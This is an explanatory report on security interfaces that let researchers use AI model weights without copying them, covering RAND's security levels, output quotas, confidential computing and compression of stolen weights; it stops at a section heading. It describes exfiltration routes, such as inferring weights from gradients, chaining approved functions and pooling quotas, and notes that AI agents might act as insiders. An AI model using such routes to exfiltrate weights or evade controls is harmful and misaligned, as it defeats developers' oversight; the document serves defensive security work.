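# Research interfaces that replace direct access to AI model weights

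## What researchers do with model weights, and why copies are a risk

A mediated research interface is a service that lets a researcher train, probe or edit an artificial intelligence (AI) model without holding a copy of it. The researcher sends a request, and a server that holds the model carries it out and returns only the result. Researchers at AI developers have mostly instead run programs on machines that can open the model's files, and anyone who can open those files can copy them.

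The files hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run the model when combined with its architecture. Raw access means being able to read these numbers, and so to copy them.

### Weights and the operations on them

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The architecture specifies which numbers the model multiplies and adds, and in what order. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer.

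A network with two weights can show the basic operations. Its architecture multiplies the input by the first weight, then multiplies the result by the second. If the weights are 2 and 0.5 and the input is 3, the first step gives 6 and the second gives an output of 3. This calculation from input to output is called the forward pass, and the 6 is an activation, an intermediate number that the model computes. In a language model, the input is text cut into word fragments called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next.

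Suppose the correct output was 5. A common score for the error is the square of the gap between the actual output and the correct one, here 4. The backward pass works back through the network from this score to compute gradients, the rates at which the score would change if each weight changed slightly. The gradient is −6 for the first weight and −24 for the second. Both are negative, so raising either weight slightly would reduce the error. If training raises each weight by one hundredth of the size of its gradient, the weights become 2.06 and 0.74, and the output for the same input rises from 3 to about 4.57. Developers repeat this process over billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model.

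Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on far less data than its original training used. For instance, a hospital group might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that it could cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold on OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

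The saving comes from the shape of the added numbers. A model keeps its weights in large grids, or matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA substitutes

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as W. (Some versions also multiply BA by a constant.) If W has n rows and n columns, then B is n by r and A is r by n, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, the documentation of a company that runs a commercial training service. The number r is the rank, and the service sets it to 32 by default. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, W holds 67,108,864 numbers, while B and A together hold 2 × 8,192 × 32 = 524,288. That is about 0.8 percent of the original.

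Keeping W fixed helps security because W can stay on the server while a researcher trains B and A. The researcher can even download B and A, since they are of little use without W.

LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning on some tasks but not others. *LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, reports that in experiments on Llama and Qwen models, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the dataset outgrew the capacity of the added weights. Even at rank 1, it also matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where the model tries a problem and training rewards good answers. The article attributes this to how little information a reward carries. Ten thousand mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits if every attempt is marked right or wrong, while a rank-1 LoRA on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 3 million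 trainable numbers. Thinking Machines sells LoRA training and has an interest in this result, though the article does describe where LoRA does worse.

Interpretability research uses the same objects to study how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, mostly by reading activations and sometimes by altering them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can look for a pattern in them, but one who sees activations can train a small classifier to tell from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier cannot tell, the model probably does not carry that information forward and so has no basis for pandering. This is stronger evidence than a collection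 of harmless answers, although a classifier may also fail because it is too crude.

### The ordinary workflow

At most AI companies, researchers do all of this in programs they write themselves. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the usual arrangement, in which a researcher writes a Python script that runs on a machine with access to the weights, loads them, and performs whatever computation the researcher wants. The essay's "informed guess" is that 90 percent of researchers who fine-tune models at leading developers work this way.

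Researchers value direct access to model weights because it lets them run whatever code they want. They can implement a new training algorithm the same day they think of it, or print a layer's activations to see what it is doing. But a program that can do any computation on the weights can also save them. The weights are already in memory, so one more line of code can write them to disk under another name. That copy can then be exfiltrated, meaning moved out of the developer's control without authorization.

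The weights of leading models run to terabytes, and RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, notes that this size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Redwood Research is less reassured because machine learning work routinely produces very large files, and a thief could split the weights into fragments and take them out gradually.

Raw access also creates risks that don't involve theft. A researcher can run the model on a research server with no record of what it produced. They can also fine-tune it for an unapproved purpose, or test prompts on it until they find some that fool it, which matters if the company uses that model to monitor its staff and systems. The essay applies all of these points to AI agents that do research, because an agent that writes and runs training scripts needs the same permissions as a person who does.

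An insider here is a person or AI agent who misuses access that the organization granted. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The article also includes OpenAI's statement that its main shared code repository does not contain model weights.

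### Why a copy is worse than misuse of a service

People misuse hosted models too, but a company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy.

They cite two attacks that show the difference. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, for under $200 of computing. Zhan and colleagues removed similar protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Hosting did not prevent the second attack, but the provider could still notice the pattern, close the account and repair the service. A developer can't do any of this once the weights are on someone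 else's disk.

A copy is also cheap to use. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would pay only the running cost. They would also need the architecture, but that is a much smaller secret, since many employees know it and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

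Distillation can partly achieve the same end without the weights. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which works even when the teacher is available only through a service. But the student is an imitation, and its developer has to pay for the queries and the training, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the original model.

Most of what researchers know about uncontrolled copies comes from models that developers released on purpose. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), there is no central point from which to observe how such models are used, and developers cannot retract them. Hidden marks in the weights or output may help trace models derived from the original, but the marks are hard to preserve once others can modify the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026)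 reports that thousands of the text models in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Fewer people might hold a stolen model than hold these, at least at first. But a developer can test a model and filter its training data before a planned release, and cannot prepare this way for a theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain companies. It also states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Models have leaked, however. RAND cites leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and ranks at least one of them, perhaps both, among the leading models of the day. Nobody could take those copies back. The case for protecting weights therefore rests more on how bad and how permanent a loss would be than on a record of thefts.

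### Levels of access

Several kinds of access fall between a chat window and a copy of the weights, and each supports research that the more restricted kinds do not.

| Access | What the user gets | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | Answers to typed prompts | Trying by hand to provoke a harmful answer |
| Programming interface (API) | Answers to prompts sent by a program | Running a test of several thousand questions |
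| Output probabilities | The model's probability for each possible next token | Estimating how often a rare answer would occur, without waiting for it |
| Fine-tuning | A version of the model trained on the user's examples | Checking whether a suppressed ability returns |
| Activations and gradients | The intermediate numbers, and the results of the backward pass | Looking for traces of the user's politics inside the model |
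| Raw weights | Any computation at all, and the ability to copy | All of the above, on the researcher's own machine |

Researchers often group access into three grades: black-box access to inputs and outputs, grey-box access to some internals, and white-box access to everything. They disagree on where fine-tuning belongs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and reserves white-box for access to gradients and training with the user's own scoring formula. Casper and colleagues' comparison does not include fine-tuning in grey-box access.

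*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) raises a deeper objection to any single scale, which is that the kinds of access are not always separate. A user may be able to work out one part of a model from another. In the two-weight network, anyone who sees the input 3 and the activation 6 can divide 6 by 3 and learn that the first weight is 2. The same principle applies to a real model, but each activation there mixes many weights, so an attacker needs many observations and has to solve for the weights together. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. Sharing a small subset is unlikely to do much harm, while certain combinations of weights and activations may let a user reconstruct the rest.

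The same paper uses the term "de facto white-box" access for what a mediated interface aims to provide, which is a way for users to run arbitrary processes on a model indirectly without being able to copy its parameters. The paper lists evaluation techniques ranging from simple test sets to interpretability and fine-tuning, and copying is the only entry that, in principle, full white-box access allows and de facto white-box access does not. In practice, designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once remains an open area of research, according to the paper.

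Members of the public who use a closed model already work through an interface. They send text, the company's servers run the forward pass, and text comes back. The people with direct access to the weights are mostly the developer's own staff. Kembery and colleagues point out that research on model access has tended to neglect this group in favour of the public. RAND believes that most uses of the weights do not require the ability to read them freely. If that is right, many researchers could move to an interface as well. How far a developer could take this depends on what research it would lose and who would still need the weights themselves.

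## RAND's three designs for access without copying

RAND described three such interfaces in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of what an AI developer would have to do to keep its most capable models from being stolen. The study is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were national security officials, security specialists from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies, and two insider-threat specialists.

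RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, asked experts how feasible each was for different attackers, and worked with the experts to determine which protections would be needed. The interfaces are therefore recommendations based on expert judgment. RAND did not build them, and it cautions that not every expert supported every recommendation.

### Five security levels

The study groups protections into five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

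| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main change in how people reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls and a log of who used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, and the company tracks copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use approved interfaces and cannot read the weights directly |
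| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits output and protects weights during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stay on an isolated network or in special tamperproof devices |

RAND intends the levels for comparing security measures with their likely results, not as a compliance standard. In 2024, it said no one could yet reach SL5.

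The big change for researchers comes at SL3, where even authorized users lose direct read access to every copy of the weights. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, so staff may still have files they can open and copy. At SL3, a company can still deliberately copy the weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, but several people, including a senior executive, must approve each case.

Sella Nevo, the study's first author, explained the reason for this rule in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees and is 98 percent sure that each of them would never steal the weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, so a theft is more likely than not. A developer may need many more than 50 people to work with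 its models. Nevo proposes letting them use the weights without being able to read them.

RAND describes three designs for access without copying, which it labels A, B and C. A developer can use different designs for different kinds of work, as long as every route to the weights uses an approved one.

### Design A: certified functions

In design A, researchers can call only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to misuse. Ordinary use of a model requires only one function, which takes text and returns either tokens or logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its token probabilities.

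For fine-tuning, RAND proposes two functions that only trusted researchers can call. The first runs a forward pass, which takes embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model) and returns the final layer's output. The second runs a backward pass, which takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs.

The two-weight network introduced earlier shows how a training step would work. Its weights are 2 and 0.5, the input is 3, and the correct output is 5.

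1. The researcher sends 3 to the first function. The server multiplies it by both weights and returns 3.
2. The researcher's own computer works out the error, (3 − 5)² = 4, and the gradient for the output, 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
3. The researcher sends −4 to the second function. The server works backwards through the weights, −4 × 0.5 × 2 = −4, and returns this as the gradient for the input.

The researcher now knows that a slightly larger input would reduce the error. But the weights are still 2 and 0.5, because neither function changes them. RAND does not describe a function for changing the weights, so the learning has to happen somewhere else.

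Training could happen outside the model. A researcher can use the input gradients to train extra embeddings that go in front of every prompt, a method called prompt tuning. They can also train a small network on their own computer that takes the final-layer results as input, which requires only the first function. These methods are useful, but they can't replace full fine-tuning. They also can't replace LoRA in its usual form, because LoRA's added matrices sit next to the original weights inside the model.

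The alternative is a third function that makes the server update the weights. The server can compute the gradients for the two weights, −6 and −24, during the backward pass and then adjust the weights itself. It should not send the gradients to the researcher, who could use them to work out the weights. Dividing −24 by the −4 the researcher had sent gives 6, the activation between the two weights, which reveals the first weight, as shown earlier. Dividing −6 by (−4 × 3) gives the second weight, 0.5.

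A large model usually adds up the gradients from many tokens, which makes this harder, but the danger is the same in principle. With RAND's two functions, the researcher would learn only that the weights multiply to 1, which is equally true of 4 and 0.25. (In such a simple network, the product is enough to imitate the model. Real networks have nonlinear steps between their layers, so they do not reduce to one number like this.)

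Deciding which functions are safe is not easy. RAND gives the example of a function that reads one weight by its position. Its code does not copy the whole file, and a single call reveals almost nothing, but a program can call it for each position in turn until it has read every weight. At a million calls per second, this would take about two days for a model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a function reveals over all the calls a user could make. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply arbitrary loss functions, which are the formulas that score a model's errors.

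Functions that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call this a composition attack and write that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest that the chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or that engineers could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that those do not leak. Both defences make it harder to try new methods, because these often consist of familiar operations in a new order.

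This is the main drawback of design A. A researcher with a new training algorithm may have to wait for a new certified function, and at SL3 at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Nevo suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that a company might certify about 50 functions for its staff, but said that some people interviewed for the study had complained about being limited to predefined code.

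### Designs B and C: any code, with limits on what leaves

Design B lets researchers write any code they want and upload it to a secure server that holds the weights. The server runs the code and returns the results through a channel that lets only a small amount of data out. The limit applies to all output, because a program could disguise the weights as something else. Security then depends on the weights being much larger than the results researchers need, and no one has to judge whether each program is safe.

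In design C, researchers can run any code and see as much output as they want, but only in a secure room or on an isolated network. The computers have no outside network connection, their USB ports and Bluetooth are disabled, and guards or other security measures keep storage devices from entering or leaving. Researchers can leave only with what they remember or write down.

This works because weights are so large. A handwritten page of 3,000 hexadecimal digits holds 1.5 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights would fill more than 600 million pages. Smaller secrets are harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the study's framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. An isolated room may therefore protect a model's weights but not the method that produced them.

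RAND considers design C promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but it costs more than the other designs and is harder to scale. Researchers have to travel to the room, and the developer has to provide enough computers there. It may also become harder to make sure nobody is carrying a digital device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into. A guard looking for memory sticks could easily miss it.

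Nevo sees the room as a place for rare cases. In the interview, Nevo said that some people believe researchers need to read large parts of the weights freely for certain interpretability work, but called this "contested". Design C would let that work continue if they are right, and a developer could keep the room small if they are wrong or if only a few projects need such access. RAND points out that current versions of popular interpretability and debugging software would not qualify under any of the three designs, because they give users full access to the weights.

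### What SL4 adds

The SL3 interfaces are mostly software, and a capable attacker may know of flaws that the software's makers have not found. RAND therefore moves the most important protections into hardware at SL4. The weights stay in a physically separate setup, which may be one machine or a whole data centre. Hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, limits the total output across all of the setup's connections. RAND suggests a yearly maximum of about 5 percent of the size of the weights, but says the right figure needs more research.

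All communication with the outside must also go through specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and supports only simple requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it. Taken literally, this rules out design B for anyone outside the protected setup. People outside could still use certified functions, but anyone who needed more would have to go inside.

The other major addition is confidential computing. Encryption can protect weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. An attacker who has broken into the computer can copy them at that point. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware that the rest of the computer cannot read. The hardware can also sign a record of the software it has loaded. This is called attestation, and it lets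 someone elsewhere check what is running before they trust it with a secret.

RAND sets several conditions for using this technology to protect weights. The decryption key must exist only inside the trusted environment, which must run only signed code that has passed an audit. That code may decrypt the weights, run the model and output its response, but nothing else. The environment must also withstand physical attacks.

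The rule about signed code is essential against insiders. A bank that rents a confidential server mainly wants to keep the cloud company from reading its data, and its own staff can still see that data. An AI developer has to protect the weights from its own staff. If a researcher can open a command line inside the trusted environment, they can copy the weights as they would on an ordinary server. Confidential computing can enforce a list of approved programs, but people still have to write that list and make sure none of the programs leak the weights.

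Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the technology has several other gaps. It does not protect against distillation, misuse of the model through its normal interface, or chips that someone tampered with before delivery. Attackers may also learn secrets from side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its running time or electricity use. The developer has to trust the people who set up the system and sign its code.

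### How far confidential computing had come by 2026

In mid-2024, RAND wrote that confidential computing was not yet ready for production on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Nvidia's H100 was the only GPU that supported it. By September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), customers could rent H100s with confidential computing from Microsoft and Google, but no cloud provider offered it on Nvidia's newer B100.

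Speed no longer seems to be a major obstacle to running models with confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with the protection on and off. With the protection on, running a model was about 1 to 3 percent slower with good settings and 30 to 40 percent slower with poor ones. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent slower because the GPUs constantly exchange results, which the protection encrypts.

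*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a larger performance loss on Nvidia's B300. The GPU calculated at almost full speed, but the whole system lost 13 to 27 percent of its output when serving language models. Yin and Wang traced most of the loss to the encrypted path between the main processor and the GPU, which handles transfers one at a time. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57 percent of the loss in one common type of workload. Both pairs of authors work for companies in the confidential computing business. Neither paper measured training across several servers, which the largest models require.

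These tests measure speed, and security gaps remain. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which include the H100 and the B300, control who can read GPU memory but leave the weights there unencrypted. Yin and Wang describe the memory the same way. *Confidential LLM Inference* had described the B100's memory as encrypted, but at the time its authors could not rent a B100 in confidential mode from any cloud provider. Yin and Wang add that customers cannot yet use attestation to check the software that controls the links between GPUs.

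Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial products still do not claim to resist physical attacks, so one of RAND's conditions was still unmet when their draft appeared in March 2026. Nvidia has since brought out another generation, Rubin. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that Rubin would extend confidential computing to a full rack of chips and reach customers in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia has announced that systems are shipping. The larger protected area should help with large models, but it does not in itself stop someone who can open the rack.

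On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential computing also disables detailed profiling of GPU programs, because a profiler could leak protected data. This would make it harder for a researcher to find out why a new training method was slow.

### A device that holds the weights

At SL5, RAND allows two ways to store weights. One is a completely isolated network, similar to design C but stricter. Several people have to approve anything that leaves, no one may work alone, and no more than 50 gigabytes can leave per month by any route. RAND expects training to take place there, along with any research that needs direct access to the weights.

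The other is meant for models in everyday use and borrows from the hardware security module (HSM). Organizations use HSMs to protect their most important cryptographic keys, such as those used to certify the identity of websites. An HSM signs a message with the key and returns the signature, but has no function for releasing the key. RAND proposes a version for machine learning, in which the weights would exist only inside a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights.

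In effect, this is design A built into hardware. It would also restrict the choice of loss function, so that nobody could extract the weights even with all the requests the device is likely to receive in its lifetime. RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals, because even a group of insiders could not get around the permitted functions.

But RAND knew of no existing device of this kind, and one would be much harder to build than an ordinary HSM because a cryptographic key is tiny, while a leading model fills many GPUs that have to exchange data quickly. RAND left open how the devices would stay synchronized during training, whether they could copy weights to each other, how much freedom researchers would have, and how to keep someone from working out the weights from gradients and model outputs. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would require help from national security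 agencies, and Nevo has since proposed a national programme for it in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow down the most capable states.

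The most controversial measures were those that would make work slower or collaboration harder. RAND describes a "heated debate" over limits on output. Some experts thought these limits would be very effective and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm research. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and RAND argues that better interfaces would make this choice less painful.

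Security experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, and many brought it up without being asked. Hardly anyone had used it on GPUs at the time, so their support reflected hope more than experience of seeing it work.

### A stricter version from 2026

The most detailed revision of RAND's ideas comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and consults security staff from several of them. The first draft of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a larger network that has no outside connection. Each enclave has a physical limit on how much data can leave.

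RAND's SL3 requires only one of the three designs for any given kind of access, while the Task Force combines features of all three. Code in an enclave must pass testing and be signed, as in design A. Output has a hard limit, as in design B, and the whole network is isolated, as in design C. Combining these measures gives more protection if one fails, but removes the freedom that made designs B and C attractive to researchers.

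The draft lists interpretability research among the activities that need direct access to the weights, so this research would take place in an enclave, where the draft bans interactive coding. Interpretability researchers often run a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to try next. Under these rules, they would have to submit each new piece of code for testing and signing before running it.

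In the larger network outside the enclaves, people and AI systems could run experiments with less review and use lower-risk models. An AI model inside an enclave might also send out an experiment plan for less capable models outside to carry out. This would save bandwidth and might suit a lot of research, but it would not help someone who wants to study the protected model itself.

The Task Force has not yet set the output limit. It also lists as an open question whether checks on combinations of approved operations can work for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

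## Running any code under an output limit

RAND suggested numbers for an output limit in design B, which lets researchers run any code next to the weights but restricts how much data comes back. Researchers upload code and data through one connection and receive results through another, so nothing can leave through the upload connection.

A gigabyte (GB, a billion bytes) of output can't carry more than a gigabyte of information, even if a dishonest researcher encrypts the weights or disguises them as a chart. That is a thousandth of the size of a one-terabyte (TB, a trillion bytes) model. The security team therefore only needs to count the bytes that leave.

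An output limit has to count everything that leaves, including any message that a program hides in the timing of its replies. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), thinks a developer could keep such side channels negligible. Greenblatt proposes putting several independent counters on the same cable, some built with different manufacturing processes in case one kind of hardware contains a backdoor. The cable should also be too slow to carry the weights out quickly, even if every counter fails.

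A cap does little to protect anything small. The 2026 post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a private LoRA of 100 megabytes (MB), which someone could copy out in 2.4 hours through a connection that allows 1 GB a day. The same connection would let a researcher take out about 170 million words of the model's answers a day as plain text, including answers to questions the developer forbids. RAND warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

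### RAND's quotas

RAND illustrates design B with several figures, which are easier to compare as yearly amounts for a 1 TB model.

| RAND's example | Output per year | Share of a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| Total output below 1 percent of the weights per year | Under 10 GB | Under 1 percent |
| A server that returns 400 kilobytes (KB) per hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35 percent |
| One researcher with 1 GB per month | 12 GB | 1.2 percent |
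| 50 accounts with 1 GB per month each | 600 GB | 60 percent |

These figures are inconsistent. RAND describes the hourly limit as about 100 bits per second, but 400,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 3,600 seconds is about 890 bits per second. That is 111 bytes per second, so RAND may have confused the two units. At the hourly limit, a server would need more than three months to deliver one researcher's monthly quota. A single researcher who used the full quota all year would also exceed the 1 percent limit.

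The number of accounts matters most. RAND's example has 50, but elsewhere in the same security level it allows up to 100 people to have this kind of access. If all 100 used their full quotas, they could take out 1.2 TB a year, which is more than the entire model. RAND's figures are only examples, but a developer who adopted the 50 personal quotas would allow out about 170 times as much data as one who adopted the hourly limit.

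A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. Many leading models also use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only some parts of the network process each token, and a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. If the original weights take up 16 bits each, these two savings together would reduce the data a thief needs to a sixteenth of the original size. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, and preferably smaller still.

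With the tenfold reduction, a thief has to copy out 100 GB to steal a 1 TB model. One researcher with an output limit of 1 GB per month would need 100 months, more than eight years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. Fifty researchers working together would need two months.

A personal quota therefore stops a lone insider but not a group, and the group's members need not have agreed to work together. An outside attacker who took over fifty researchers' computers would control all fifty quotas. Fifty AI agents with their own accounts might also act alike if they ran on the same model.

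The developer also needs a cap on total output, which makes the personal quotas much smaller. If 50 researchers share 1 percent of a 1 TB model per year, each gets 200 MB a year, or about 17 MB a month. If the 1 percent applies to the discounted size, each gets 1.7 MB a month. A shared pool would be more flexible, since few researchers need their full allowance every month, but one careless user could use up the whole pool.

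RAND's total cap at SL4 is about 5 percent of the weights per year, or 50 GB per year for a 1 TB model. A thief who captured all of that output would need two years to collect the discounted 100 GB. The SL5 limit of 50 GB per month is twelve times as high for a model of this size, but it applies to exports that people have reviewed, whereas design B releases data automatically.

### Studying activations under a quota

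Even 17 MB a month is enough for many test scores, charts and notes, but it is far too little for downloading a model's activations to study elsewhere.

Consider a model with 126 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the activations for one token take up

126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes,

or about 4.1 MB. RAND's 1 GB monthly quota would hold about 240 tokens, which is roughly 180 words of English. The 17 MB share would hold four tokens.

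Suppose a researcher repeats the earlier test, in which an auditor trains a classifier to find out whether a model keeps track of its user's politics. The activations for 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each would take up 4.1 TB. That is several times the size of the weights the limit protects, and exporting it all would take more than 340 years under the quota.

The researcher can instead train the classifier on the server. A simple linear classifier has about one number for each activation it reads, so separate classifiers for all 126 layers would total 4.1 MB, however many prompts the researcher used. A list of their accuracies would take up less than a kilobyte. NDIF, a research service for interpretability, already runs its users' analysis code on the servers that hold the weights.

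The drawback is that researchers have to decide what to measure before they see the data. An unexpected pattern in the activations may not show up in a summary designed to measure something else. Researchers can still inspect small pieces, since one layer's activations for one token take up only 33 KB, and 1 GB would cover about 30,000 such pieces. But a program that accidentally returned every activation for a 300-token prompt would exceed the month's quota. RAND notes that developers may need new tools to use the quota efficiently and to keep researchers from using it up by accident.

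Greenblatt suggests placing researchers' own servers next to the data centre that holds the weights, with one limit on data passing between the two and another on data going to the outside world. The first limit could be looser, because data on the researchers' servers would still be inside a restricted area. Researchers could then keep large datasets there and take out only their conclusions. This would help most when they analyse the same activations in several ways.

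### How small a stolen copy could be

In 2024, RAND allowed for tenfold compression of stolen weights. More recent research suggests that thieves could compress them further, because they can take a badly degraded copy and repair it later with more training, whereas a company compressing a model for customers needs it to work well and run quickly.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained the restored model on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the amount used to train the original. It scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the compressed copy had preserved most of what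 the model needed for the test. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to 14.

The results for larger models are less clear. A 7-billion-weight model fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues also estimate that compression of 100-fold or more might be possible, based on how closely the restored weights of larger models matched the originals. They did not run full tests of the model's abilities for the most extreme case, a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, so the 100-fold figure is a projection. A developer setting a limit for several years may still want to plan for it.

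The table applies different amounts of compression to RAND's quotas, again for a 1 TB model.

| Reduction in size | One researcher, 1 GB per month | Fifty accounts, 1 GB per month each | Whole server, 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 years | 20 months | 285 years |
| 10-fold | 8.3 years | 2 months | 29 years |
| 16-fold | 5.2 years | 5 to 6 weeks | 18 years |
| 100-fold | 10 months | 6 days | 2.9 years |

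At 100-fold compression, a personal quota of 1 GB would no longer stop even a patient insider working alone, but the limit on the whole server would still prevent theft of the weights for nearly three years.

Developers can do little to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried extra training, which increased the size of the compressed copy by only 3 to 10 percent. They had more success with a hidden watermark that recorded when and where a copy was made. The watermark survived a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

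### Anthropic's egress controls

The main known deployment of output limits is at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level defined in its own policy and separate from RAND's SL3. The protections include "egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic that suggests a theft.

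Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls as preliminary and more experimental than most of the 100 or so others Anthropic introduced. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who has broken into much of the system would find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed. It may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and sees the controls as preparation for this. To set any limit, Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which has already helped it detect and respond to suspicious activity.

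Neither this report nor the shorter announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, gives the actual limits. Neither mentions personal quotas for researchers or a server like the one in design B. Under a separate rule, Anthropic employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires after a limited time.

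The ASL-3 standard covers insiders with no access to the systems that process the weights. It does not cover the people design B is meant for, because it treats insiders who have that access, or can request it, as a more advanced threat that is out of scope. Anthropic's experience therefore suggests that a large developer can measure and restrict the data leaving its systems while it serves customers, but it provides little evidence on whether researchers could work under a monthly quota.

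In early 2026, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* still cited the May 2025 announcement as its source on Anthropic's controls, and did not specify any limits. Keri Warr, one of the researchers behind the work it describes, is at Anthropic. According to a reader's comment on the post, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses the security of "multi-terabyte model weights". Larger weights would make any fixed limit more effective, because a thief would have more data to remove.

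### Customers' text as a way out

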